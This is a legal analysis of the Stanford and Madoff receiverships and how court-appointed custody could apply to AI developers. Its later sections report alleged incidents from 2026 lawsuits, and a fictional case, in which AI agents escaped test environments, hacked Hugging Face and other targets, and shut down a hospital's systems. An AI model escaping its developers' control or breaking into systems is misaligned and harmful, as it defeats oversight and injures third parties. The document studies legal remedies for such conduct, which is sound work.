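The SEC (2025) announced that the court had entered final judgments on January 29, 2025, against Stanford and seven other defendants, five of them his companies, in what it called an $8 billion Ponzi scheme. The receivership was then almost 16 years old. In the *Final Judgment* against Stanford Financial Group Company, the judge set the amount owed at about $2.23 billion and treated Janvey's collections and payments to investors as satisfying it. Janvey had shut almost all of the American businesses in the first three weeks, under the formally temporary order of February 2009, so the final judgment could make little difference to them.

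Investors also waited a long time for their money. Janvey did not ask the judge to approve a first distribution until January 2013, in *Receiver's Motion for Approval of Interim Distribution Plan* (Janvey, 2013). In August 2025 he filed his final accounts and a plan for the last distribution, and the judge approved the plan that October. In March 2026 Janvey filed the schedule for that distribution, which totals more than $339 million for over 14,000 claimants or groups of claimants.

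The cost of the receivership has angered many investors. In a petition, *17 Years, Half Our Savings Lost* (Escalona, 2026), Jaime Escalona, who founded a coalition of Stanford's victims, put recoveries at $2.82 billion and costs at about $575 million, including $506.5 million in professional fees and expenses. He attributed the figures to Janvey's August 2025 accounts and March 2026 schedule. By those figures, costs equaled 20.4 percent of the money recovered.

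Court records support the total recovered and the final payment. The petition's figure for earlier payments to investors, $1.65 billion, looks too low. Adding the final distribution brings it to $1.99 billion, but *Joint Reply Brief of Appellants* (Janvey and Lovett, 2026) puts investors' share at more than $2.1 billion. Escalona's figures also leave about $255 million that went to neither investors nor costs. If the brief is right, some of that money did go to investors, and costs cannot have been much more than a quarter of recoveries.

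| | American receivership | Antiguan liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Money recovered | About $2.82 billion | $295.8 million |
| Costs | About $575 million | $148.7 million |
| Costs as a share of recoveries | About 20 percent | About 50 percent |
| Share of investors' claims paid | About 47 percent, with the final payment | 2.6 percent |

The 47 percent is Escalona's figure and excludes interest. It is a good result for a fraud of this size. Janvey and Lovett cite a Minnesota judge who ranked a recovery of just over 30 percent among the very best outcomes in large fraud cases. It is also much better than anyone could have expected in April 2009, when the estate's cash covered less than 1 percent of the debt. But investors waited more than 14 years for the settlements that supplied most of the money, and some died before it arrived.

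A receivership over an AI developer need not last as long as Stanford's. Janvey spent most of those years suing third parties and paying claims, and a receiver appointed to secure models and computing resources would not need to do either. The takeover, which is the part relevant to custody, took weeks. The Stanford case gives less reason for confidence about how such a receivership would end, because Janvey never had to return a working company to its owners.

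Janvey's pay as receiver was still in dispute in 2026. Over more than 15 years, 44 professional firms worked more than 540,000 hours on the receivership, and the judge withheld between 10 and 35 percent of their fees until he could assess the results. Janvey asked for about $43 million, which covered the withheld fees, an adjustment for the delay and the work of preparing the fee applications. In October 2025 the judge awarded $14.9 million, roughly half of the amount withheld. The SEC, which had requested the receivership, defended the cut, partly because investors had waited so long. Janvey appealed, and Law360's *5th Circ. Ponders Stanford Scheme Receiver's $30M Fee Bid* describes a later hearing at which one appeals judge questioned the reason for withholding the money.

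## The Madoff trustee and the separate statute for failed brokers

Stanford's investors paid for their receivership out of the money Janvey recovered. Bernard Madoff's New York brokerage had collapsed two months earlier in an even larger Ponzi scheme, but his customers have paid nothing toward the cost of recovering their losses. His firm was covered by the Securities Investor Protection Act of 1970 (SIPA), in which Congress set special rules for failed brokerages. The case began as an equity receivership and became a SIPA case three days later.

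### From a receiver to a trustee

Madoff founded his firm in 1960. One of its businesses was market making, which meant buying and selling shares so that other brokers could trade without waiting. Another traded for the firm's own account. The fraud was in a third business, which claimed to invest customers' savings. On December 11, 2008, the FBI arrested Madoff and the SEC sued him and the firm. The next day Judge Louis Stanton appointed the lawyer Lee Richards as receiver, according to the *Trustee's First Interim Report* (Picard, 2009).

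On December 15 the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit funded by the brokerage industry, asked the same court to liquidate the firm under SIPA. The SEC agreed to combine its case with SIPC's application, and the firm consented. That day the court issued a protective decree, the order that opens a SIPA case. In the decree, the court replaced Richards with a trustee, Irving Picard, appointed Picard's law firm as his counsel, and moved the case to the bankruptcy court. Richards kept control of only Madoff's London affiliate, until the judge discharged him the following March.

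The receivership had secured the firm for the few days SIPC needed to prepare its application. It could also support that application, because a receivership over a broker is one of the conditions that allow a SIPA case to begin. SIPC had asked Picard to serve on the day the news broke, as he recalls in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* (2026). A standing body that already knows whom to ask can act almost as fast as a regulator seeking an ex parte order.

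### How a SIPA case works

Congress passed SIPA after a series of brokerage failures in which customers lost their cash and securities or had them tied up in long bankruptcies. Most registered brokers must belong to SIPC and pay assessments into its fund. As Judge Srinivasan (2014) explained in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation*, a regulator that learns a member is in or near financial difficulty must notify SIPC. SIPC may then go to court if it finds that the firm has failed, or is in danger of failing, to meet its obligations to customers. At least one other condition, such as insolvency, must also exist. A judge who grants the application must appoint a trustee and send the case to the bankruptcy court.

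SIPC does not have to show that anyone broke the law, so an honest broker that runs out of money can end up under a SIPA trustee.

The trustee has the usual powers of a bankruptcy trustee and some extra duties toward customers. He gathers the cash and securities that the broker held for customers into a customer fund, which only customers may share, in proportion to their claims. Landlords, suppliers, employees and tax authorities can be paid only from the firm's other assets, known as the general estate. In the Madoff case, Picard (2026) reported in *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* that there were 450 general claims, for about $1.7 billion, and no money to pay any of them.

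If the customer fund is too small, SIPC advances up to $500,000 to each customer with a claim for securities, and less to those with claims for cash. The advances matter most in the early years. By the end of June 2009, Picard had allowed 543 claims and committed $231 million of SIPC's money to them, more than two years before the first payment from the customer fund.

SIPC also pays the trustee, his lawyers and every other administrative cost if the general estate cannot. By March 31, 2026, these costs had reached $2.81 billion, including about $1.83 billion in fees for Picard's own law firm. That is about 18 percent of what he had recovered, close to the 20 percent that Janvey's Stanford receivership cost, but the brokerage industry, rather than the victims, paid for Picard's work. One drawback is that customers who don't pay the bills have little reason to challenge them, which leaves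 that job mainly to SIPC and the judge.

SIPA's deadline for customer claims is harsh. Madoff's customers had six months from the published notice to file, and neither Picard nor SIPC could extend the deadline for any reason. Picard warned them that a claim even one day late would fail. In June 2009 he mailed a last reminder to 7,766 past and present customers who had not filed.

### The sale of the market-making business

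Madoff's market-making business was real, and SIPA directs a trustee to sell such parts of a failed firm where he can. All trading had ended on December 12, when the two organizations that cleared and settled the firm's trades stopped acting for it. Picard kept the market-making staff on the payroll and hired the investment bank Lazard to find a buyer. Forty-six potential bidders signed confidentiality agreements, but only four made offers.

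The best early offer came from a Boston firm, Castor Pollux, later renamed Surge Trading. It would pay $500,000 at closing and up to $15 million more, depending on the business's future revenue and trading. Madoff had recently valued the business at $700 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trustee agrees to sell part of Madoff's business to reimburse victims*. His valuations deserve little trust, but Picard said in a Madoff Trustee (2009) press release that the initial payment was low because the business had been closed since December 12 and needed a lot of capital to restart.

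An auction in April raised the price. Picard (2009), in *Trustee Announces Winning Bid Of Up To $25.5 Million*, reported that Castor Pollux would pay $1 million at closing and up to $24.5 million in deferred payments through December 2013. The sale closed on June 17, 2009, six months after trading stopped.

Almost none of the deferred money arrived. Picard's accounts for March 2026 show that the sale brought in a total of $1,419,801.63, less than 6 percent of the advertised maximum. The likely reason is that Surge closed in October 2011 for lack of capital, according to *Surge, Trading Firm, Built on Madoff Platform, Closes Doors* (2011), a blog post that summarizes a trade-press story. Picard also wound down the rest of the firm, which had 140 employees when trading stopped. The last three left at the end of June 2009.

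### Deposits minus withdrawals

A customer's share of the fund depends on his "net equity". SIPA defines this as what the broker would have owed him if it had sold all the securities in his account on the day the case began, minus anything he owed the broker. The definition assumes that the account contained securities, but Madoff had bought none. He used old market prices to invent profitable trades, and some of the prices he reported fell outside the exchange's range for the day of the supposed trade. His last customer statements showed almost $64.8 billion in imaginary balances.

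Picard decided to credit each customer with the cash they had deposited, minus the cash they had withdrawn. Many customers argued that he should use the balances on their last statements instead. They had trusted those statements, planned their retirements around them and paid tax on the reported profits, and they said that SIPA existed to protect such expectations.

The Second Circuit sided with Picard in *In re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2011). Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that SIPA does not prescribe a single method of calculating net equity for every case, and that Picard's method was the most consistent with the statute's definition. The deposits and withdrawals were the only accurate entries on the statements. Paying customers for imaginary profits would also have reduced the money available to those who had lost real deposits. The court left room for other methods,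 so customers of other failed brokers may still be able to rely on their account statements. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2012.

Three hypothetical customers show how the method works. Each receives 72.848 percent of their allowed claim, the total share Picard had paid through his seventeenth distribution in February 2026.

| Customer | Deposited | Withdrew | Last statement | Claim | Result |
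|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $5 million | $2 million | $9 million | $3 million | About $2.19 million, plus an advance of up to $500,000 |
| Clark | $1 million | Nothing | $3 million | $1 million | Paid in full, with the help of an advance |
| Ellis | $5 million | $7 million | $4 million | None | May have to return up to $2 million |

Adams's claim is $3 million, which is $5 million minus $2 million. The $9 million on his statement doesn't affect it. The fund has paid him $2,185,440, and a full SIPC advance brings his total to $2,685,440, leaving him owed $314,560. Later distributions go to him until he has received $3 million, and after that SIPC begins to recover its advance.

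A larger claim under the customers' method might not have helped Adams. Suppose Adams, Clark and Ellis were the only customers and the fund held $3 million. Under Picard's method, Adams would receive $2.25 million, Clark $750,000 and Ellis nothing. If each customer claimed the balance on his last statement, Adams's claim would be three times as large, but he would receive only about $1.69 million and Clark about $560,000. The remaining $750,000 would go to Ellis, who had already taken out $2 million more than he put in.

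The method is harder to defend for people who left their money with Madoff for decades. The SEC supported deposits minus withdrawals but wanted Picard to adjust the figures for inflation. The Second Circuit rejected both inflation adjustments and interest in 2015, because SIPA does not compensate customers for the time they went without their money. A customer who deposited $1 million in 1988 therefore has the same claim as one who deposited $1 million in 2008, although the first gave up far more purchasing power.

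### Customers who withdrew too much

Customers like Ellis were common. According to SIPC (2009), 4,903 accounts were active when the firm collapsed, and the owners of 2,568 of them had received more than they had deposited. The owners of the other 2,335 had lost about $21.2 billion in total.

Picard can sue a customer like Ellis for the excess without accusing him of knowing about the fraud. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover certain transfers made in the two years before a case begins, so the amount Ellis might have to return depends on how much he withdrew in that period. A recipient normally has a defense if he acted in good faith and gave value for the money. In 2020 the Second Circuit held that customers had not given value for withdrawals of imaginary profits, and that the two-year limit did not block Picard's recovery.

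These cases can be slow and painful. Three members of the Sage family and two family businesses went to trial in January 2022, thirteen years after the collapse, and the court entered a $16.88 million judgment against them. Their last appeal ended in June 2024. Picard could consider a customer's finances before demanding money, and he says his hardship program helped about 530 account holders.

### The money recovered and the separate Victim Fund

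By August 21, 2026, Picard had recovered or reached agreements to recover about $15.49 billion, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026) website. Less than $1 billion came from the firm's own bank accounts, securities and unfinished trades. Almost all the rest came from settlements, many with people and funds that had withdrawn money before the collapse. The estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower, supplied more than 30 percent of the total, according to Sherwood News' *41,000 Bernie Madoff victims have now got 94% of their losses back*.

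As of July 3, 2026, the Madoff Trustee site listed 2,659 allowed claims, worth about $20.3 billion, out of 16,521 filed. The allowed claims belong to 2,291 accounts, because some accounts produced several claims. SIPC (2026) says that 1,547 of those accounts will have been paid in full after the February distribution, including everyone with a claim of up to about $1.8 million.

Picard rejected 10,734 claims, almost two-thirds of the total, because the people who filed them had no account with Madoff. Many had invested through feeder funds, which pooled their investors' money and passed it to Madoff. The courts agreed with Picard that only the funds were Madoff's customers. Investors could still benefit if their fund had a valid claim and passed on what it recovered.

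The Justice Department ran a separate program for them, the Madoff Victim Fund, with money that prosecutors had recovered. Unlike Picard, it paid investors who had come in through feeder funds (The Jewish Press, 2024). Nearly 41,000 people qualified, and the tenth and final distribution brought their recovery to 93.7 percent of their losses, according to Axios' *Some Madoff victims recoup 94% of losses as process concludes*. This percentage doesn't measure Picard's performance, because the fund paid a different and much larger group, most of whom had lost less than $500,000.

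### The two procedures compared

| | Equity receivership | SIPA case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | In principle, any company whose property is at stake in a suitable lawsuit | Brokerages that belong to SIPC |
| Who starts it | Usually a regulator | SIPC |
| Trigger | Evidence of a violation and a need to protect property | A broker has failed its customers or may do so, and a further condition such as insolvency exists |
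| Rules | The receivership order and the courts' past practice | SIPA and much of the Bankruptcy Code |
| Who pays | Normally the receivership estate | SIPC, if the general estate cannot |
| Purpose | To preserve property while a lawsuit proceeds, sometimes by running a business | To return customers' property and close the firm |

SIPA is more predictable because Congress settled many questions before any broker failed. A customer can find out in advance that he ranks ahead of creditors such as the broker's landlord, how long he has to file and how much SIPC may advance. Stanford's investors had to wait for a judge to decide such matters. Even under SIPA, the Madoff case has taken many years. The dispute over net equity lasted until 2012, and 55 of Picard's lawsuits were still active in the spring of 2026.

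SIPA's detailed instructions are also useful only for brokerages, whereas a judge can tailor a receivership order to a hotel or a data center.

### The SEC's suit for Stanford's customers

The SEC tested those limits after the Stanford collapse. Stanford's American brokerage was a member of SIPC, but the Antiguan bank that issued his CDs was not. In August 2009 Janvey asked SIPC whether it would open a case for the brokerage, so that people who had bought CDs on its advice could receive advances. SIPC refused because the brokerage had never held their money or CDs.

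In June 2011 the SEC formally asked SIPC to change its mind and threatened to sue. The brokerage was insolvent and in receivership, so the only real dispute was whether the CD buyers were its customers. The SEC argued that Stanford had run all his companies as a single fraud and that courts should ignore the legal boundaries between them. It relied on a 2000 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit treated investors as a broker's customers even though they had paid an affiliate. Those investors had no reason to know they were dealing with a different company, and their money had largely been used for the broker's benefit. Stanford's bank and brokerage shared a name and a logo, some buyers had made out their checks simply to "Stanford", and CD money had kept the brokerage in business.

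SIPC still refused, so the SEC sued to compel a SIPA case, the first time it had used that power. The trial judge held that he had to decide for himself who counted as a customer rather than defer to the SEC. He ruled for SIPC in 2012.

The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed that ruling in July 2014. Judge Srinivasan wrote that SIPA protects customers against a broker who fails as custodian of their property, but not against a bad investment, even one the broker sold them by fraud. If a broker lies to a customer about a stock, keeps the stock for him and then fails, the customer gets the stock back under SIPA, whatever it is now worth. Both sides agreed that the buyers' money had gone into the bank's accounts, and the SEC did not claim that the brokerage had held their certificates. Treating the bank and the brokerage as one company would not have helped the buyers, because their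 CDs would then have been loans to the broker, and SIPA excludes anyone whose money is part of the broker's capital, such as a lender.

The distinction must have seemed arbitrary to the victims. SIPC could pay up to $500,000 to each of Madoff's customers, who had given a broker money for shares he never bought, but it paid nothing to Stanford's customers, who had bought CDs that existed but were nearly worthless. Yet the court's reading fits the words of the statute better than the SEC's, and the American disclosure documents for the CDs said that they had no such protection. Some buyers said that the brokerage's staff had told them the opposite. According to SIPC (2014), the SEC decided that September not to appeal further, five years after Janvey's first request.

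### What a custody statute for AI developers could borrow

A court cannot use SIPA to place an AI developer in custody, because the statute covers only brokerages that belong to SIPC. If a developer owned such a brokerage, a SIPA trustee could take over the brokerage but not the developer itself. The Stanford ruling also suggests that judges will not extend the statute to losses it was not written to cover, even when a federal regulator asks them to.

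Congress could still copy much of SIPA's design. A custody statute for AI developers could specify which companies it covers, including affiliates that hold model weights or computing resources, to avoid a five-year dispute over corporate boundaries. It could create a standing body of trained custodians who are ready to take over, with costs covered by a fund that developers pay into. It could also let a judge act on a danger to the public without first finding a violation, as a SIPA case can begin without one.

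The trigger for custody would be the hardest part of the statute to write. Accountants can often tell from a broker's books whether it can return its customers' property, but no comparable records show whether an AI model is too dangerous to leave with its developer. A SIPA trustee finishes by paying out the customer fund and closing the firm, but an AI developer's model weights would still exist after it closed, so Congress would also have to decide who may keep, sell or delete them.

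## Which lawsuits could place an AI developer under a receiver

Congress has written a custody statute for brokerages but not for AI developers, so anyone who wants a receiver over a developer must use an existing kind of lawsuit. The kind of lawsuit determines who may sue, what wrong the plaintiff must prove, and whether the judge may consider danger to the public when deciding whether to appoint a receiver.

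| Plaintiff | Wrong to prove | Does danger to the public count? | Does the law mention receivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | False or misleading statements to investors, or another securities violation | Only if investors would care about it | Not in the general securities statutes |
| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | Yes, if consumers are likely to suffer substantial injury | No |
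| Creditors and shareholders | Usually default, insolvency, fraud or a breach of directors' duties | Rarely | In some state laws, mainly for insolvent companies |
| California's attorney general and local prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Yes | Yes |
| Private groups in California | The same, plus a loss of their own money or property | Yes | Yes |
| Florida's attorney general | An unfair or deceptive practice, or a public nuisance | Yes | Yes, for unfair or deceptive practices |

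### False safety statements to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which describes its business and its risks. The SEC can sue if the document contains a false statement that a reasonable investor would think important. For some of these claims, the agency need only prove carelessness, not intent to deceive.

AI developers now discuss catastrophic risk in these documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, amended its registration statement on November 10, 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed two days later for four nonprofits, quotes the statement's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to underwrite. The passage discloses a risk and is not evidence that Anthropic misled anyone.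 But it shows that a developer's account of its own dangers can become a statement to investors, and the SEC can sue over such statements if they are false.

A developer could say a great deal about safety without giving the SEC a case, depending largely on how it worded its claims. "No model has ever escaped our test environment" is a statement of fact that the company's own logs could disprove. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, which is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

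Even a strong case would not normally lead to a receiver. According to Bloomberg Law (2021), the SEC often asks for one when it believes a defendant may waste assets. It also has other ways to remove a dishonest executive. Theranos, a blood-testing company, deceived its investors about a technology that also gave patients unreliable results. In 2018 the SEC ended the control of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, without a receiver, through a settlement in which she gave up her voting control, returned 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

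But Holmes agreed to those terms. An executive who refuses to settle can stay in charge until the case ends, so the main advantage of a receivership over a ban is speed. To get a receivership, the SEC would have to show why investors could not wait, because section 21(d)(5) requires the remedy to be for their benefit.

### The Federal Trade Commission after AMG

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, so it does not have to show that anyone bought shares. It can sue a company for deceiving consumers, for example by telling users that a model is safer than it is. It can also sue over unfair practices, which Congress defined as those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition.

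In federal consumer law, an unfairness claim comes closest to a lawsuit over danger. The FTC has brought such claims against companies with careless computer security. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the agency proceed against Wyndham, a hotel group, after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole customers' payment details. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer that tests hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment. But Wyndham settled and agreed to a security program and annual audits, and its managers stayed in charge.

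Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC ask a federal judge for an injunction when a company is breaking the law or is about to. For decades, judges also used the section to order refunds, and they appointed receivers to keep the refund money safe. The Supreme Court ended refunds under the section in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), after a lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not orders to pay money.

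*AMG* did not limit the FTC's power to seek injunctions, but it removed the usual reason for a receiver, which was to protect money for refunds. Later in 2021, the Eleventh Circuit lifted an FTC receivership because of that decision. In 2023 the same court left in place a receivership over Simple Health Plans, which had sold limited health coverage as if it were full insurance. The FTC had accused the company of breaking its telemarketing rule. Section 19 of the FTC Act allows refunds when a company breaks such a rule, so the receiver still had money to protect.

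Under these two decisions, the FTC could have a stronger basis for a receiver in a children's privacy case than in a case about catastrophic risk. Congress directed the FTC to treat violations of its children's privacy rule like violations of its other consumer protection rules. If the FTC proved that a chatbot company had illegally collected data from children, it could probably seek money under section 19, and with it a receiver. Proof that the company's models might cause a catastrophe might support only an injunction. A solvent developer could still defeat the request for a receiver in the privacy case by paying what it owed.

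The FTC could instead argue that a receiver is the only way to make a company obey an injunction. *AMG* does not rule this out, because the receiver would be appointed to prevent violations, not to hold money for refunds. But the agency would need evidence that the company's managers could not or would not obey the injunction.

In the fall of 2026 the FTC was still at the investigation stage. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), CBS News and ABC News reported on September 30 that the agency had confirmed a probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that on October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents. Such a demand is not an accusation, and the companies' managers keep all their powers while they answer it.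 The records it produces could still become evidence in a later request for an injunction.

### Creditors and shareholders

Private plaintiffs obtain many receivers, but usually because a company cannot pay its debts. Bloomberg Law notes that lenders with a claim on all of a business's property often ask for receivers. In *Bollinger v Bollinger*, a stockholder asked a federal judge for an emergency receiver over a company. At a hearing on March 31, 2025, the judge said the stockholder had not yet met the burden of proof. The stockholder renewed the request three weeks later, arguing that confidential information showed the company was deeply insolvent. Stockholders of a leading AI developer with billions of dollars in cash could not make that argument.

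Fraud can justify a receivership without insolvency, but judges still look for a threat to assets. In 2025, the federal district court in South Dakota appointed a receiver over two related companies, Benaiah Capital and Benaiah Digital. It cited evidence of potential fraud, deceptive statements by Benjamin Wiener, and an imminent danger that more assets would disappear.

Shareholders of some AI developers could make a less usual argument, that the directors ignored a danger to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce this duty, and the threshold can be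 lower at a listed company. But the law gives directors wide discretion over this balance and does not provide for a receiver when they strike it badly. A judge who agreed with the shareholders would be much more likely to order the directors to reconsider a decision than to replace them.

### Section 17203 of California's code

California law comes much closer to allowing a receivership for public safety. Section 17203 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Injunctive Relief* (2023), lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary, "including the appointment of a receiver", to prevent practices that amount to unfair competition or to restore money or property that someone lost through it. The part about prevention does not mention property.

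That wording avoids the main obstacle in federal court, the Netsphere test's requirement that a receiver protect someone's interest in property. A California judge could appoint a receiver simply to stop a practice, if the appointment was necessary. The section also does not require the order to benefit investors.

California defines "unfair competition" to include any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, whether or not it harms a competitor. A plaintiff can therefore base a case on a violation of another law, such as one against breaking into computers, even if that law has no provision for receivers.

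The attorney general, district attorneys and certain county and city lawyers can sue without having lost anything themselves. Anyone else must have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over, a requirement that California's voters added in 2004. Advocacy groups can sometimes meet this requirement. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy.

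The weak point of section 17203 is that no prominent case appears to show a California judge using it to take a large, solvent company away from its managers. A defendant could also argue, much as under the second Netsphere condition, that a receiver is not "necessary" if an injunction would do. California judges, like federal ones, regard a receivership as a drastic remedy.

Two decisions under other California laws suggest how judges might approach such a case. In a public nuisance suit over lead paint, a state appeals court in 2017 largely upheld an order that three large companies, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, pay to remove the paint from older homes. It told the trial judge to hold a hearing on appointing a suitable receiver for the cleanup fund. The receiver would have managed only the fund, leaving the companies under their own managers. In 2008 the California Supreme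 Court upheld a much more intrusive receivership, in which a receiver won permission to demolish a dangerous building in Santa Monica. But the legislature had expressly provided for receivers over substandard buildings whose owners ignored repair orders.

A state receiver would also have less geographic reach than a federal one, because the federal statute that extends a receiver's control to every district in the country does not apply to state courts. A California judge with authority over a developer could order the company and its officers to hand over passwords and data centers, even those in other states. But an independent cloud provider in Texas might refuse to cooperate until a Texas court ordered it to.

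### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Two lawsuits filed within days of each other in November 2026 rely on California's unfair competition law. On November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the case for the plaintiffs.

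The nonprofits first cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company. Platkin LLP then lists later incidents involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, unauthorized access to an Australian health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the developers do not fully understand their own systems, cannot reliably control them, and have themselves said that the consequences could be catastrophic.

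According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers; and
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

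The hacking claim is the strongest legally, because breaking into computers is already illegal. The developers still have a defense, since hacking laws usually punish people who knowingly gain access without permission, and the people at the companies may not have known what the agents were doing. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence are more ambitious, because a judge would have to find that a whole line of research is unfair, or a public nuisance, before it has caused the disaster the nonprofits fear. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (September 2026) reported skepticism among lawyers about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

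In the complaint's title, the plaintiffs ask for injunctive relief and do not mention a receiver. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) describes the goal as a freeze, and Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that the nonprofits want an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An injunction suits that goal better than a receivership because a judge can order five companies to stop the same activity on the same day, so none gains an advantage over the others. Receivers over all five would first have to take charge of Google's search engine, Meta's social networks and SpaceX's rockets, or separate the AI work from the rest of each business.

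### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days later. His case is narrower and offers a stronger basis for appointing a receiver. He is a public prosecutor, so he does not have to show that he lost money. He is also suing only one defendant and has a particular event to prove.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. It alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had removed or left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. In the weeks before the attack, the complaint alleges, OpenAI missed or ignored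 signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. California law lets public officials sue to abate, or remove, a nuisance. Under both claims, a judge can consider danger to people who never dealt with OpenAI.

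OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri criticized the lawsuit, saying that Bonta appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

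Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The title of Bonta's complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". A receiver would fit within "other equitable relief", and section 17203 would let the judge appoint one. But an order to change practices would rely on OpenAI's own managers to carry it out. The demand for profits adds little to the case for a receiver, because nothing in the allegations suggests that OpenAI is hiding money.

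Bonta's complaint about secrecy is more useful for that purpose. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If OpenAI kept withholding records after a judge ordered it to produce them, Bonta could argue that nobody can supervise the company from outside. At this stage the judge has easier options, such as ordering OpenAI to produce the records, fining it if it does not, or sending an independent expert to inspect its systems.

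### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida has gone further than California in asking a judge to intervene before trial. In June 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for unfair practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. Most of the allegations are about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. The state asks for permanent injunctions and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, among other relief.

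On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) summarizes his position as a claim that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He also points out that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for restraint, and argues in the motion that they have "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

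Florida's law on unfair and deceptive practices would support a stronger request. It lets a judge appoint a receiver, restrict a defendant's future activities, or order a business reorganized or dissolved. Uthmeier has concentrated on rules for OpenAI's conduct that would make further development conditional on independent safeguards, which is closer to asking for a monitor than a receiver.

The motion was still pending in mid-November. According to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny relays, OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing, and a spokesperson said training would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. The timing does not prove that the motion caused the pause, but the pause does make a receivership harder to justify, because a judge would be reluctant to remove managers who had already stopped the activity in dispute. A plaintiff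 could answer that a voluntary pause can end at any time, but a judge could address that by ordering OpenAI to maintain the pause.

### One developer tested twice

A fictional developer, Larkfield, illustrates how the stricter federal test would apply to these facts. Larkfield has $20 billion in cash and pays its bills on time. During testing, agents running on its newest model escaped and shut down a hospital's computers for a day. Larkfield plans to train a more capable model next month. The case is before a federal judge in Texas, who must apply the three Netsphere conditions.

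In one version, Larkfield has told the truth. It reported the escape within hours, and it has always warned customers and investors that its models might escape. The FTC sues, claiming that the testing is unfair to consumers. In the other, Larkfield raised $5 billion of its cash in a recent share offering. It stated in the registration statement that no model had ever escaped, although its executives had already read internal reports of nine escapes. The SEC sues for fraud.

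| Condition | Larkfield told the truth | Larkfield lied to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear need to protect an interest in property | Fails | Doubtful, because the money is safe |
| No adequate milder remedy | Probably fails | Fails, unless the managers defy the judge |
| Benefits outweigh burdens | Might pass if the danger is grave | Might pass if the danger is grave |

The truthful Larkfield should defeat the request on the property condition alone. The hospital has property that needs protection, but a receiver would take Larkfield's property, and neither the hospital nor the FTC claims to own any of it. The lawsuit is about the model in an ordinary sense, as the FTC might reply, but the dispute is over how Larkfield may use the model, not who should have it. A judge can settle that with an injunction.

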